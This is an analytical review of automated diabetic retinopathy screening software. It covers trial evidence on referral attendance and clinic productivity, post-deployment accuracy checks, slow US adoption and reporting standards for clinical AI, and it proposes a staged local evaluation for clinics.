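Leigh and colleagues combined the Rwandan trial and ACCESS with four non-randomized studies. People were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after automated screening (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The absolute gain averaged 24 percentage points and ranged from about 12 to 42. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

The biggest gains came from ACCESS and the US study with historical records, which both compared people who had positive results with people who had only a routine referral. The reviewers think this shows that automated screening helps most where no screening program exists. That is plausible, but comparing such different groups would produce a large difference even if the software had no effect on anyone's willingness to attend. The four studies that compared automated with human grading found smaller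 gains of 12 to 24 points. The Tanzanian result, which came after the reviewers' search, falls in the middle of that range and is better evidence than any of the non-randomized studies.

Leigh and colleagues also write that one more patient completes a referral for about every four screened. Their data cover only people who were referred, so the benefit per person screened is much smaller. The Tanzanian figures, which suggest one more attendance for about every 25 people screened, are a better guide for planning.

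### Specialist time in Bangladesh

Getting more patients to specialists helps only if the specialists have time to see them. Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested whether a system from the maker of IDx-DR could free some of the specialists' time at a busy eye clinic in Bangladesh. They randomized clinic days instead of patients, because one patient's shorter visit makes room for another on the same day.

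The software examined eligible patients with diabetes on all 105 days. On the 54 control days, these patients then saw a specialist whatever the result. On the other 51 days, those with a negative result went home without seeing one. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on control days, an increase of 40 percent. Counting all patients, with and without diabetes, the increase was about 21 percent.

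The specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour whether or not the clinic used the software's results (858 patients in 763 hours with them, 920 in 819 hours without). The whole gain came from 331 patients whose visits the software completed, which freed their places for others. This worked because the clinic always had more people waiting than it could see. A clinic with fixed appointments would gain nothing until it changed its schedule.

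Treatments scheduled for diabetic eye disease did not increase, with 0.61 a day with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that software can take healthy people out of a specialist's queue, but not that the freed time led to more treatment.

The software probably missed disease in some of the 331 people it sent home. Measured against human graders, its sensitivity was 93.9 percent and its specificity was 84.0 percent, which implies roughly six missed cases. These misses do not reduce the productivity score because the paper's definition of productivity assumes that care by the software is at least as good as care by a specialist. The trial involved only three specialists at one organization, and Abràmoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the software.

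### A second test for macular edema in Hong Kong

Screening programs that use two-dimensional retinal photographs refer many people for suspected diabetic macular edema (DME) who do not have it. In *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these referrals by adding an OCT scan and software to read it. They evaluated the system in two steps.

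The researchers began with a silent run on 603 patients at a hospital in Hong Kong between 2020 and 2023. The software classed 7.2 percent of 1,200 scans as ungradable and 4.4 percent of the rest as uncertain. Its sensitivity for diabetic macular edema (DME) was 98.8 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent. The researchers then randomized 276 people whose screening photographs had suggested DME. The 139 in the standard group were referred automatically on the basis of the photograph alone. For the other 137, the referral decision also took into account the software's reading of the scan.

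False referrals fell from 69.1 to 24.1 percent of all referrals. The paper also reports a specificity of 86.5 percent for the new pathway and 0 percent for the standard one, with 100 percent sensitivity for both.

Because the standard pathway referred everyone in the trial, with or without DME, its specificity had to be zero and its sensitivity 100 percent. Neither figure describes photographic screening in general, because the trial did not include the many people whose photographs had shown no sign of DME.

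The false-referral figure for the standard group also largely reflects who entered the trial. About 30 percent of the group had DME, so about 70 percent of its automatic referrals were bound to be false. Only the other group's result is useful. About 95 of its 137 members did not have DME, and roughly 82 of them avoided a referral under the new pathway.

The formal test was easy to pass. The researchers needed to show that the new pathway's share of false referrals was no more than 20 percentage points higher than the standard pathway's. Because the standard share was near 70 percent, the new one would have had to approach 90 percent to fail. The confidence interval for the reduction was 32 to 58 points, which is much stronger evidence than the test required.

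The new pathway referred everyone with DME, but that was only about 42 people, so its safety is less certain than it appears from the published figures. The published interval for sensitivity is 100 to 100 percent, which cannot be right for so small a group. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 92 percent. The silent run also supports high sensitivity, with a lower limit of 94.5 percent.

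Randomization added little to this trial. For ethical reasons, every participant eventually saw a specialist, so the groups' care could not diverge as it did in Tanzania. Scanning all 276 people and applying both referral rules to each would have given a more precise comparison. A control group in which a trained person read the scans would have been more useful. Without such a group, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the scan itself. HealthDay (2026) reports that several of the trial's researchers had industry ties and that two hold related patents.

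### Vision loss and other missing outcomes

None of these trials tested whether automated screening prevents vision loss. The Tanzanian researchers planned to record how many patients started treatment, but they state that the trial was too small to detect a difference in treatment or sight. Assuming that 22.5 percent of participants had referable disease, only about 96 people in the automated group and 49 in the standard group attended within eight weeks, and many of them would have needed monitoring rather than treatment.

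A trial of vision loss would have to be very large. For a rough calculation, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people screened have proliferative DR, as in WHO's worked example. Suppose also that attendance rises from 18.2 to 35.9 percent, as in Tanzania, and that treatment cuts the risk of severe vision loss from 15.9 to 6.4 percent, as in the Diabetic Retinopathy Study. Severe vision loss would then fall from about 1.42 to 1.25 per 1,000 people screened. A trial would need about 740,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

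The calculation is crude because it applies a risk measured in eyes to people, and assumes that everyone who attends gets treated and nobody else ever does. Modern drugs may also protect sight better than early laser treatment did. But even if five times as many people had disease that treatment could help, the trial would still need about 150,000 people per group.

A trial that measured vision loss would have to last for years, because most people with moderate DR will not lose sight soon. In that time, some who skip the first appointment will attend one after a later screening, which will shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers cannot ethically prevent this by withholding later screening or treatment from the comparison group, because both are known to help.

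Shorter trials could still measure more than attendance, including how many people start treatment they need, how advanced the disease is by then, and how many unnecessary trips false positives cause. They could also continue into a second year, since a patient who made an unnecessary trip might ignore the next referral.

Governments may be better placed than researchers to study vision loss itself. Tanzania's Ministry of Health has committed to using automated grading in several regions, according to the International Centre for Eye Health. If the ministry introduced the software in a random order across regions or clinics, researchers could compare treatment and blindness between places with the software and places still waiting for it. They would not need to recruit each patient, but they would need reliable records of people's sight, including people who never reach an eye hospital.

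## Accuracy and uptake in routine use

Routine screening usually lacks the independent diagnosis that each trial participant receives. When the software works autonomously, specialists check its positive results but nobody re-reads the negatives, so missed cases are found only at a later screening or when the patient's sight gets worse.

### Why clinics have to re-read some negatives

Suppose two clinics each screen 10,000 people. At both, the software flags 1,000 people and specialists find disease in 500 of them. The figures available to the two clinics are identical, but the software missed 20 people with the disease at one and 200 at the other.

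| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, disease confirmed | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged, no disease | 500 | 500 |
| Cleared, disease present (unseen) | 20 | 200 |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 96% (500 of 520) | 71% (500 of 700) |

Re-reading a random tenth of the negatives would find about two missed cases at clinic A and 20 at clinic B. The clinics would then have to multiply those numbers by ten, because they checked all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives. If clinic B skipped this step, it would overestimate its sensitivity as 96 percent (500 out of 520).

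Even when calculated correctly, clinic A's sensitivity is a rough estimate. Two missed cases in a sample of 900 are compatible with about 2 to 72 among all 9,000 negatives, which puts the sensitivity between 87 and nearly 100 percent. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish clinic A from clinic B.

The triage arrangement modelled in England would provide this information as a by-product of its random check of 10 percent of negatives, whereas a family doctor's office using an autonomous system would have to pay someone to collect it.

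### Google's system after 600,000 patients in India

The best published check of this kind comes from Tamil Nadu, in southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's ARDA system to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues re-read a sample of the photographs taken between January 2019 and July 2023. Most of the team worked for Google, its sister company Verily or Aravind.

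About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the software, at Aravind and elsewhere. Three US ophthalmologists graded each image and discussed disagreements. The published analysis covers 4,537 Aravind patients from 45 sites, with one image each. Because the sample included negatives in their natural proportion, the researchers could estimate sensitivity without reweighting.

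| | Severe or proliferative DR | Vision-threatening DR (also counts DME) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradable photographs | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 97.0% (92.6–99.2) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4) |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| PPV | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Cases the software would not have referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The software graded four of the 146 severe or proliferative cases as moderate and could not grade some others, about 13 judging from the published sensitivity. The clinics refer patients with moderate disease or ungradable photographs to an ophthalmologist, so the miss rate was zero. With 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent.

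All the unreferred cases in the last column had signs of DME. They were about 15 people in the sample, or about 2,000 if the same rate held for all 600,000 patients. The real number may be lower, since a finding in the other eye could have triggered a referral. It may also be higher, because the graders inferred DME from hard exudates, without OCT scans.

Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders eventually agreed. Images that experts cannot agree on are probably also the hardest for software, so this choice favors the system. The headline figures are also for advanced disease, which is easier to detect than the moderate DR at which the clinics start referring patients.

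The software also often graded disease as more severe than the ophthalmologists did. It graded 123 photographs as severe nonproliferative DR, and the ophthalmologists put only 37 in that category. A clinic that used the software's grades to assign urgent appointments would give many of them to people who could wait.

Ungradable photographs were a bigger burden. The software could not grade 20.9 percent of the images for DR, compared with 13.1 percent for the ophthalmologists, and the share rose to 32.5 percent in patients over 60. It rejected 947 images and found moderate or worse DR in 674, so at least 36 percent of all images met a criterion for referral. Some of the rejected images may have been early attempts, since staff could take three photographs of each eye and then use drops. The developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect accuracy on the remaining images. Brant and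 colleagues say each institution could in principle choose its own threshold.

### Use and payment in the United States

In the United States, three cleared systems (LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS) compete in a market that was still very small when last reliably measured. Since January 2021, clinics have been able to bill for an automated reading under its own procedure code, 92229, so its use can be traced in records and insurance claims.

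*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records from 62 health care organizations. Among 4.96 million patients with diabetes, the code for AI-based detection appeared 3,440 times by the end of 2023, or about 69 times per 100,000 patients. Use barely changed between 2021 and 2023, going from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients.

More than 80 percent of the patients who had automated readings lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. A few organizations probably account for most of this use, so the pattern may reflect their locations more than who benefits from the technology.

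Insurance claims also show low use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched the claims of 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023 and found 14,133 uses of AI software of any kind. Of these, 10,575 were analyses of heart CT scans, so retinal screening accounts for at most 3,558.

Use was higher in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, counted 157,956 claims for AI services in 2023, up from 4,135 in 2018. Retinal screening was among the five most used services but ranked below an AI analysis of electrocardiograms that was used for almost 40,000 people. Rates of use for all AI services varied nearly a hundredfold between states. Minnesota had the highest rate, possibly because of a clinical trial at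 the Mayo Clinic, and Vermont and New Hampshire had some of the lowest.

These counts miss screenings that clinics did not bill separately, and they stop at the end of 2023. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) gives the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with LumineticsCore. Clinics may rarely use a system they have, so this figure and the low claims counts can both be right.

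Since then, several health systems have announced programs of their own:

| Health system | Where screening takes place | Date of announcement or start |
|---|---|---|
| Sutter Health, California | 28 primary care offices, with more planned | April 2025 |
| Sturdy Health, Massachusetts | Two primary care sites | November 2025 |
| Duke, North Carolina | Endocrinology clinics | May 2026 |

*AI Helps Make Eye Exams Easier, More Accessible* (Dugas, 2025) reports the Sutter figure. Sturdy Health (2025) announced its own service, and *Duke Launches First Large-Scale AI-Powered Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Duke Eye Center) describes the third program. The announcements show that large organizations are moving past single-site pilots. However, they give little idea of how many patients get screened, and health systems have no reason to announce a program they are closing.

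Ordering the test is also getting easier. According to the company's statement in Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, clinicians at hospitals that use Epic's record system can order an AEYE-DS examination from the patient's chart. Results appear in the chart within seconds, and a positive result alerts the ophthalmology department.

### National screening programs

Countries with organized screening have been cautious about adopting deep learning. Apart from Scotland's early use of automated triage, national programs had not widely integrated such software by 2026, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

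England still relies on human graders. Its program screens about 2.2 million people a year, and triage by software could save £8 million to £10 million, or about £4 a visit. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review found that most commercial systems lack prospective studies of implementation and comparisons of accuracy in diverse populations. The eight-system comparison in London has since provided much of the missing evidence on accuracy, but it used stored photographs and so could not study implementation prospectively.

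Scotland already uses software to clear its lowest-risk patients, and human graders now read roughly 60 percent of screening episodes. In a retrospective test on 11 years of Scottish photographs, a candidate deep-learning system left about 44 percent of episodes for people to grade, with 96.6 percent sensitivity for observable disease.

Singapore has gone furthest in adopting deep-learning screening. It uses SELENA+, the system from the Tanzanian trial, nationally to sort photographs before human graders review some of them. Using a model built before the national rollout, economists estimated that this arrangement would cut screening costs by 20 percent.

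Some of the best evidence from working clinics comes from Thailand and India, but neither example is a national rollout. The Thai evidence comes from the nine-site study within the country's screening program. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a recent review, still cites that study as its main example of a national program. The Indian deployment is confined to one hospital network, which works mostly in one state.

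### Why adoption has been slow

A clinic pays for a camera, software and support however many patients it screens. Suppose, for illustration, that these fixed costs come to $10,000 a year and each examination takes $10 of staff time. At Medicare's 2023 national payment of $45.75 for code 92229, the clinic would need about 280 examinations a year to break even. Each examination would cost $110 at 100 a year and $20 at 1,000 a year. The four-doctor practice in the Western Australian study saw 216 patients with diabetes in six months, and not all of them would have been due for screening.

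Large networks can spread the cost, and some have outside help, such as the private foundation that supports Duke's program. But there is little firm evidence about what screening costs a typical US clinic. *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) describes the economic value of AI eye exams within US health systems as not well defined. Outside the United States, there may be no fee for automated readings. A Canadian cost comparison had to use the US Medicare rate because Canada has no billing rate for them, according to AJMC (2026).

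The clinic may not get the main financial benefit, either. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains that automated examinations count toward a national quality measure of how many of a health plan's members with diabetes have had an eye exam. A better score benefits the plan, even though the clinic pays for the camera. Plans could share the gain with clinics through bonuses, but a small practice would have to negotiate for them.

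Staff time is another obstacle. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist who studies AI screening in underserved communities, says that many tools are expensive and hard to implement, and that understaffed clinics often lack the time to take the photographs. Training seems to be less of an obstacle. The director of clinic operations at Tarzana Treatment Centers, an early adopter in California, told KFF Health News that staff needed little training and called the system "a godsend." However, managers who bought the system and later gave up on it would be less likely to appear in such a report.

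The need for cameras and staff cannot fully explain why automated screening stayed flat, because human-read remote screening also needs both and grew quickly. Remote screening rose by 185 percent between 2021 and 2023 in the records that Hutton describes. It can also work well despite financial difficulties. One university's program that faced them raised its screening rate from 49 to 63 percent, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*.

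The most likely reason for the difference is that many of the organizations in those records employ eye doctors who can read the photographs. Software saves them less than it would save a rural practice with no specialist nearby. If so, the practices that would benefit most have been the slowest to adopt the technology, because they also have the fewest patients to spread the cost over.

Doctors worry about liability, but there is little evidence that this drives their decisions. Hanhart and colleagues report that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for diagnostic errors by contract, while most AI companies disclaim it and leave doctors responsible for results they did not produce. If liability were the main barrier, accepting it should have given IDx-DR a large advantage. Yet total use of code 92229, which covers every cleared system including IDx-DR, remained small.

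Referral capacity is a stronger constraint in poorer countries than in the United States. The classic criteria for screening programs require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place first. In Tamil Nadu, where more than a third of images met a criterion for referral, a health service without the support of a large eye hospital could not handle the referrals. US clinics can usually find a specialist, but Armstrong says they need firm partnerships to ensure patients get an appointment. Human-read screening sends patients to the same specialists, so limited capacity cannot explain why clinics preferred human readers to software.

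Doubts about accuracy have had the clearest effect in England, where the screening committee has asked for more evidence before changing the program. In the United States, deep-learning screening is formally accepted, with FDA clearance and the American Diabetes Association's support, but doctors may still distrust a test that produces many false alarms. Hanhart and colleagues put the positive predictive value between 12 and 51 percent at prevalences of 10 to 15 percent, but the lower figure is too pessimistic for that range. It matches the result from the Western Australian practice, where disease was much rarer.

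Low uptake therefore seems best explained by cost at low patient volume in US primary care and by incomplete evidence in England. The US explanation rests mostly on inference. A survey of clinics that declined a system, or bought one and stopped using it, would test that explanation directly.

### When the software or the camera changes

A clinic's screening accuracy can change unintentionally. Brant and colleagues list changes in camera calibration, the patient population and how staff take photographs as possible causes. They also warn that a software update meant to improve performance may make it worse.

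In the United States, the FDA controls updates partly through predetermined change control plans. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* explains that such a plan specifies which changes to the algorithm a company may make without a new application and which need renewed review. This lets companies fix small problems quickly. However, the company itself tests the permitted changes before release, and a clinic may have no independent evidence that the new version works as well on its own patients.

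A clinic or health system can check an update with little work by running the old and new versions on the same stored photographs. If the versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 patients, specialists need to read only those 150 to learn which version catches more disease and which raises more false alarms. The comparison does not reveal disease that both versions miss, so it can show that an update is no worse than the old version but not that either is good enough.

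Staff cannot use stored photographs to test a new camera, because those photographs came from the old one. They would have to photograph some patients with both cameras on the same day and compare the results. The handheld-camera survey in India showed that a new camera poses a real risk (*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*).

Between planned changes, the simplest warning signs are the weekly share of patients the software flags and the share it cannot grade. Neither takes a specialist to measure. If the flagged share suddenly halves, the clinic may be missing disease or may have started seeing healthier patients, and someone has to read photographs to find out which.

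Random re-reading is slow to reveal a decline in sensitivity. The Indian sample contained about eight severe or proliferative cases per quarter. If sensitivity for those cases had dropped to 80 percent, one quarterly sample in six would have shown no errors. Reviewers would find missed cases faster by concentrating on negatives that scored just below the cut-off, and could then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

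Few companies have published such checks. Brant and colleagues believed their report, which came seven years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR, was the first large one on accuracy after deployment for any eye-care AI device approved in the United States or Europe. They recommended that every manufacturer monitor its system and publish the results, but acknowledged that the work is costly.

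## Standards for evaluating clinical AI, applied to the retinopathy studies

Readers often cannot compare the retinopathy studies because the papers leave out different details, such as how many photographs were unusable or whether the software changed during the study. To reduce this problem across clinical AI, researchers and journal editors have written three reporting standards, each a checklist of items that expert panels voted on. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early use in clinical care, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.

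A study can be weak even if its report is complete. Kanagasingam and colleagues followed the original STARD checklist for their study in Western Australia, but only two of their patients needed a referral.

### What researchers should report

In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues added 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials. They had few examples to learn from, because only seven of the 316 registered AI trials they found in a 2019 search had published results.

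Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they used, whether it changed during the trial, and whether earlier studies tested the same version. They should describe the equipment each site needed, the users' training, and how the software's output affected decisions. They should also report any analysis of the software's errors, or explain why they did not do one.

Researchers following the item on poor-quality inputs report how much data was missing or unusable, how they handled it and what happened to the affected patients. The item won 77 percent of the vote at the consensus meeting, short of the required 80, and passed with 97 percent after the group reworded it. Liu and colleagues also separate the eligibility criteria for patients from those for data. A patient with a cataract may qualify for a trial but have photographs that the software rejects, and the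 trial's paper should account for her.

DECIDE-AI is for small studies in which the software's output already affects care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) counts the nurses and doctors who use a system as study participants alongside the patients. Researchers who follow the guideline report how they trained these users, how often and why users departed from the software's advice, and whether users improved with practice. They also list errors, harm to patients and changes to the clinic's routine.

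Researchers may modify the software during such a study if they report each change, but in a larger comparative trial, unplanned changes can make the results impossible to interpret. The experts left out users' trust in the software because nobody has an accepted way to measure it. They also dropped two proposed items on costs, so a paper could satisfy the whole checklist without helping a clinic work out whether it can afford the system.

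DECIDE-AI does not fully fit autonomous screeners because Vasey and colleagues wrote it for software that supports human decisions rather than replacing them. They also define a live evaluation as one in which the decisions directly affect patients' care. The IDx-DR trial was not live in this sense because the clinics never saw the disease results.

In *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) explained why the existing 30-item STARD checklist was not enough for accuracy studies of AI. Researchers used the word "validation" in different ways, and their papers could be unclear about how they had processed the data before giving it to the model. The team proposed a checklist that would cover model development and testing, fairness, explainability and how people interact with the software.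 The finished checklist appeared in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

Data processing may be the most useful of these topics for retinal screening, because compressing a photograph can change the result. Kanagasingam and colleagues had already reported that their software shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels.

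### Links to retinopathy research

In CONSORT-AI, Liu and colleagues cite only one paper on retinopathy screening, as an example of AI for screening and triage. That 2016 paper tested a near-identical version of IDx-DR on stored images. They do not cite the later trial in primary care. DECIDE-AI's first list of items drew on literature that included a 2020 paper on the economics and safety of AI for retinopathy screening.

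Some researchers worked on both the standards and the retinopathy studies. Michael Abràmoff, who led the IDx-DR trial, belonged to DECIDE-AI's expert group. Daniel Ting, who led the Singapore study, co-wrote DECIDE-AI and the STARD-AI protocol. This overlap is not evidence that the retinopathy studies shaped any particular requirement.

### Four studies against the checklists

The table compares four studies against five requirements. Only the Tanzanian trial began enrolling patients after any of the standards existed, so gaps in the other three are not violations. The entries for Thailand come from the study's abstract and the related fieldwork, and those for Tanzania come from the trial's protocol and announcement.

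| Requirement | IDx-DR trial | Western Australia | Thailand | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Locked before enrollment; no version number | Type of network described; no version number | Not in the abstract | Product named (SELENA+) |
| Poor photographs | Rules for retakes and eye drops; 33 of 852 people got no result | Up to three photographs per eye; failures not counted | More than a fifth rejected; referral rule changed mid-study | Patients count as needing referral |
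| Users | Beginners with four hours of training | Two nurses trained over one to two weeks; no findings on how they or the doctors used it | Nurses observed and interviewed | Staff give results and follow a counselling script |
| Setting | Camera model and type of clinic | Camera, cloud server and web server | Lighting and internet problems described | 24 hospitals; software works offline |
| Errors | Missed cases by severity; one suspected cause of false alarms | Causes of false alarms | Not analyzed in the abstract | Protocol provides for measuring both readers' sensitivity |

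The missing version numbers matter because a clinic buying the software needs to know which version produced the published accuracy and how the version on sale differs. Abràmoff and colleagues showed that IDx-DR did not change during the trial, but the FDA cleared an updated version four years later.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that the software version was among the items consistently under-reported, although the typical trial satisfied 90 percent of the checklist. Only ten of the trial reports mentioned use of the checklist, and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it.

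The IDx-DR paper gives the fullest account of poor photographs, in enough detail for readers to recalculate sensitivity under different assumptions. The Australian paper reports 386 images from 193 patients, two each. Either every eye eventually produced a usable photograph, or the paper leaves out the eyes that did not.

The Australian researchers did more to explain their false alarms, tracing them to specific causes such as drusen. Abràmoff and colleagues instead looked for groups of patients on which the software did worse, and found more false alarms in people under 65. They suspected that a shiny membrane on the surface of younger retinas looked like exudates.

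Drusen may have caused false positives in the IDx-DR trial as well. The software flagged 13 of the 26 people (50 percent) who had drusen or a related thinning of the retina, compared with 29 percent of everyone analyzed. Some of the 13 may also have had DR, so only a review of their photographs could show whether drusen triggered the flags.

The evidence from Thailand on accuracy and on nurses' work appeared in separate papers. A health service that read only the accuracy results could miss that rejected photographs led to long trips. Vasey and colleagues recommend presenting such findings together as far as possible.

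### A staged evaluation for a clinic

The checklists are for researchers writing papers. A clinic that wants to adopt a screener has to decide what to test and when to stop. It could work through four stages, starting with the one that poses the least risk to patients.

| Stage | Question | Stop or pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run on local patients | Does the software work with this clinic's cameras, files and patients? | Results are plainly wrong, or more patients lack a result than the clinic can examine another way |
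| Live use, with a person re-reading every photograph | Are the results safe, and do staff act on them correctly? | The software clears someone with severe or proliferative DR, or staff send home patients who have no result |
| Comparison of patient outcomes | Do more people with referable disease see a specialist? | Attendance has not improved by a date set in advance, or false alarms are delaying treatment for others |
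| Continuing sample checks | Is the software still accurate? | Missed cases exceed a limit set in advance, or the share of patients flagged changes without explanation |

During the silent run, only the disease result needs to stay hidden. The software should still alert the camera operator when a photograph is too poor to grade, as it did in the IDx-DR trial. Otherwise nobody will retake the photograph, and the clinic will overestimate how many patients cannot get a result.

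A silent run can expose a major fault, but it usually includes too few patients to measure sensitivity well. At the rate in WHO's worked example, 500 patients would include about 45 people with moderate or worse DR. If the software found 41 of them, its true sensitivity could be from 79 to 98 percent.

In the second stage, patients get the software's result immediately, and a human grader reads the same photographs within a few days. If the software misses even one severe case, the rollout should pause while specialists find out why. The program need not end, since human graders also miss severe disease.

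Clinics need to have seen enough severe cases before they stop re-reading every photograph. If the software misses none of 60, its true miss rate is probably below 5 percent. At the rate in WHO's example, a clinic would have to screen about 2,000 people to find 60 with severe or proliferative DR, which would take the Western Australian practice more than four years. Small practices therefore have to pool their results or rely on those of a larger network that uses the same camera and software version.

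The third stage also needs many clinics. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain as large as Tanzania's, a trial needs about 100 people with referable disease in each group, or roughly 1,100 people screened per group at WHO's rate. A gain the size of Rwanda's would take nearly three times as many. A health service could make the comparison by introducing the software at its clinics in random order. If a good trial has been done in a similar setting, the service could skip the comparison and just track attendance.

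The clinic then continues to re-read a sample of negatives for as long as it uses the software. Liu and colleagues call for surveillance after deployment and a record of every software change by version. If the clinic stores the version number with each result, it can tell which patients to recall when an update turns out to be faulty.

### What changes for models that use patient records

A model that uses structured records, such as the Michigan infection model, needs a longer silent run because researchers cannot measure infrastructure shift until late entries have reached the archive. The run should also last long enough to include outages and changes in how staff record information.

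The second stage is harder too, because these models often predict events that have not happened yet. A grader can check a photograph the same week, but researchers have to wait to see whether a patient develops an infection. The warning may also lead staff to prevent the infection, which makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Researchers may therefore need a comparison group earlier than they would for a retinal screener.

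Continuing checks have to be more frequent as well, because a new laboratory system or set of diagnosis codes can alter the model's inputs.

### Does local testing cost too much time?

One objection to repeated local testing is that it delays help for people who have no other way to get screened. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, an account of setting up such a system in northern Tanzania, describes the country's very small number of eye specialists as a major challenge. A clinic there may have nobody to grade photographs during a silent run.

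The delay can harm patients. Suppose a new program plans to screen 10,000 people a year and spends three months on silent testing, during which no other screening is available. At the rate in WHO's example, about 75 people with severe or proliferative DR would go without a result in that time. If 36 percent of them would have attended a specialist clinic, as in the Tanzanian trial's automated group, about 27 would miss a timely appointment.

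Each clinic does not have to repeat most of the testing. The International Centre for Eye Health's report *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of four commercial systems on the same set of Tanzanian photographs. One such comparison can help many clinics choose a system.

Each clinic would then need only a brief check of its own equipment, perhaps on its first 50 patients. Staff should also run some stored photographs with known disease through the clinic's system, because 50 new patients would probably include only one or two severe cases. A fault like the one in Toronto, where the software flagged every kidney, would show up on the first day. After the check, the clinic could start giving patients their results while graders elsewhere re-read the photographs.

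Skipping even this check would be most dangerous where specialists are scarce. A patient the software wrongly clears may not have another eye examination for years, and one it wrongly flags may have to pay for a long trip. Where the alternative is no screening, it makes sense to accept somewhat lower accuracy and start sooner, but a check that takes a few days would barely delay the start.
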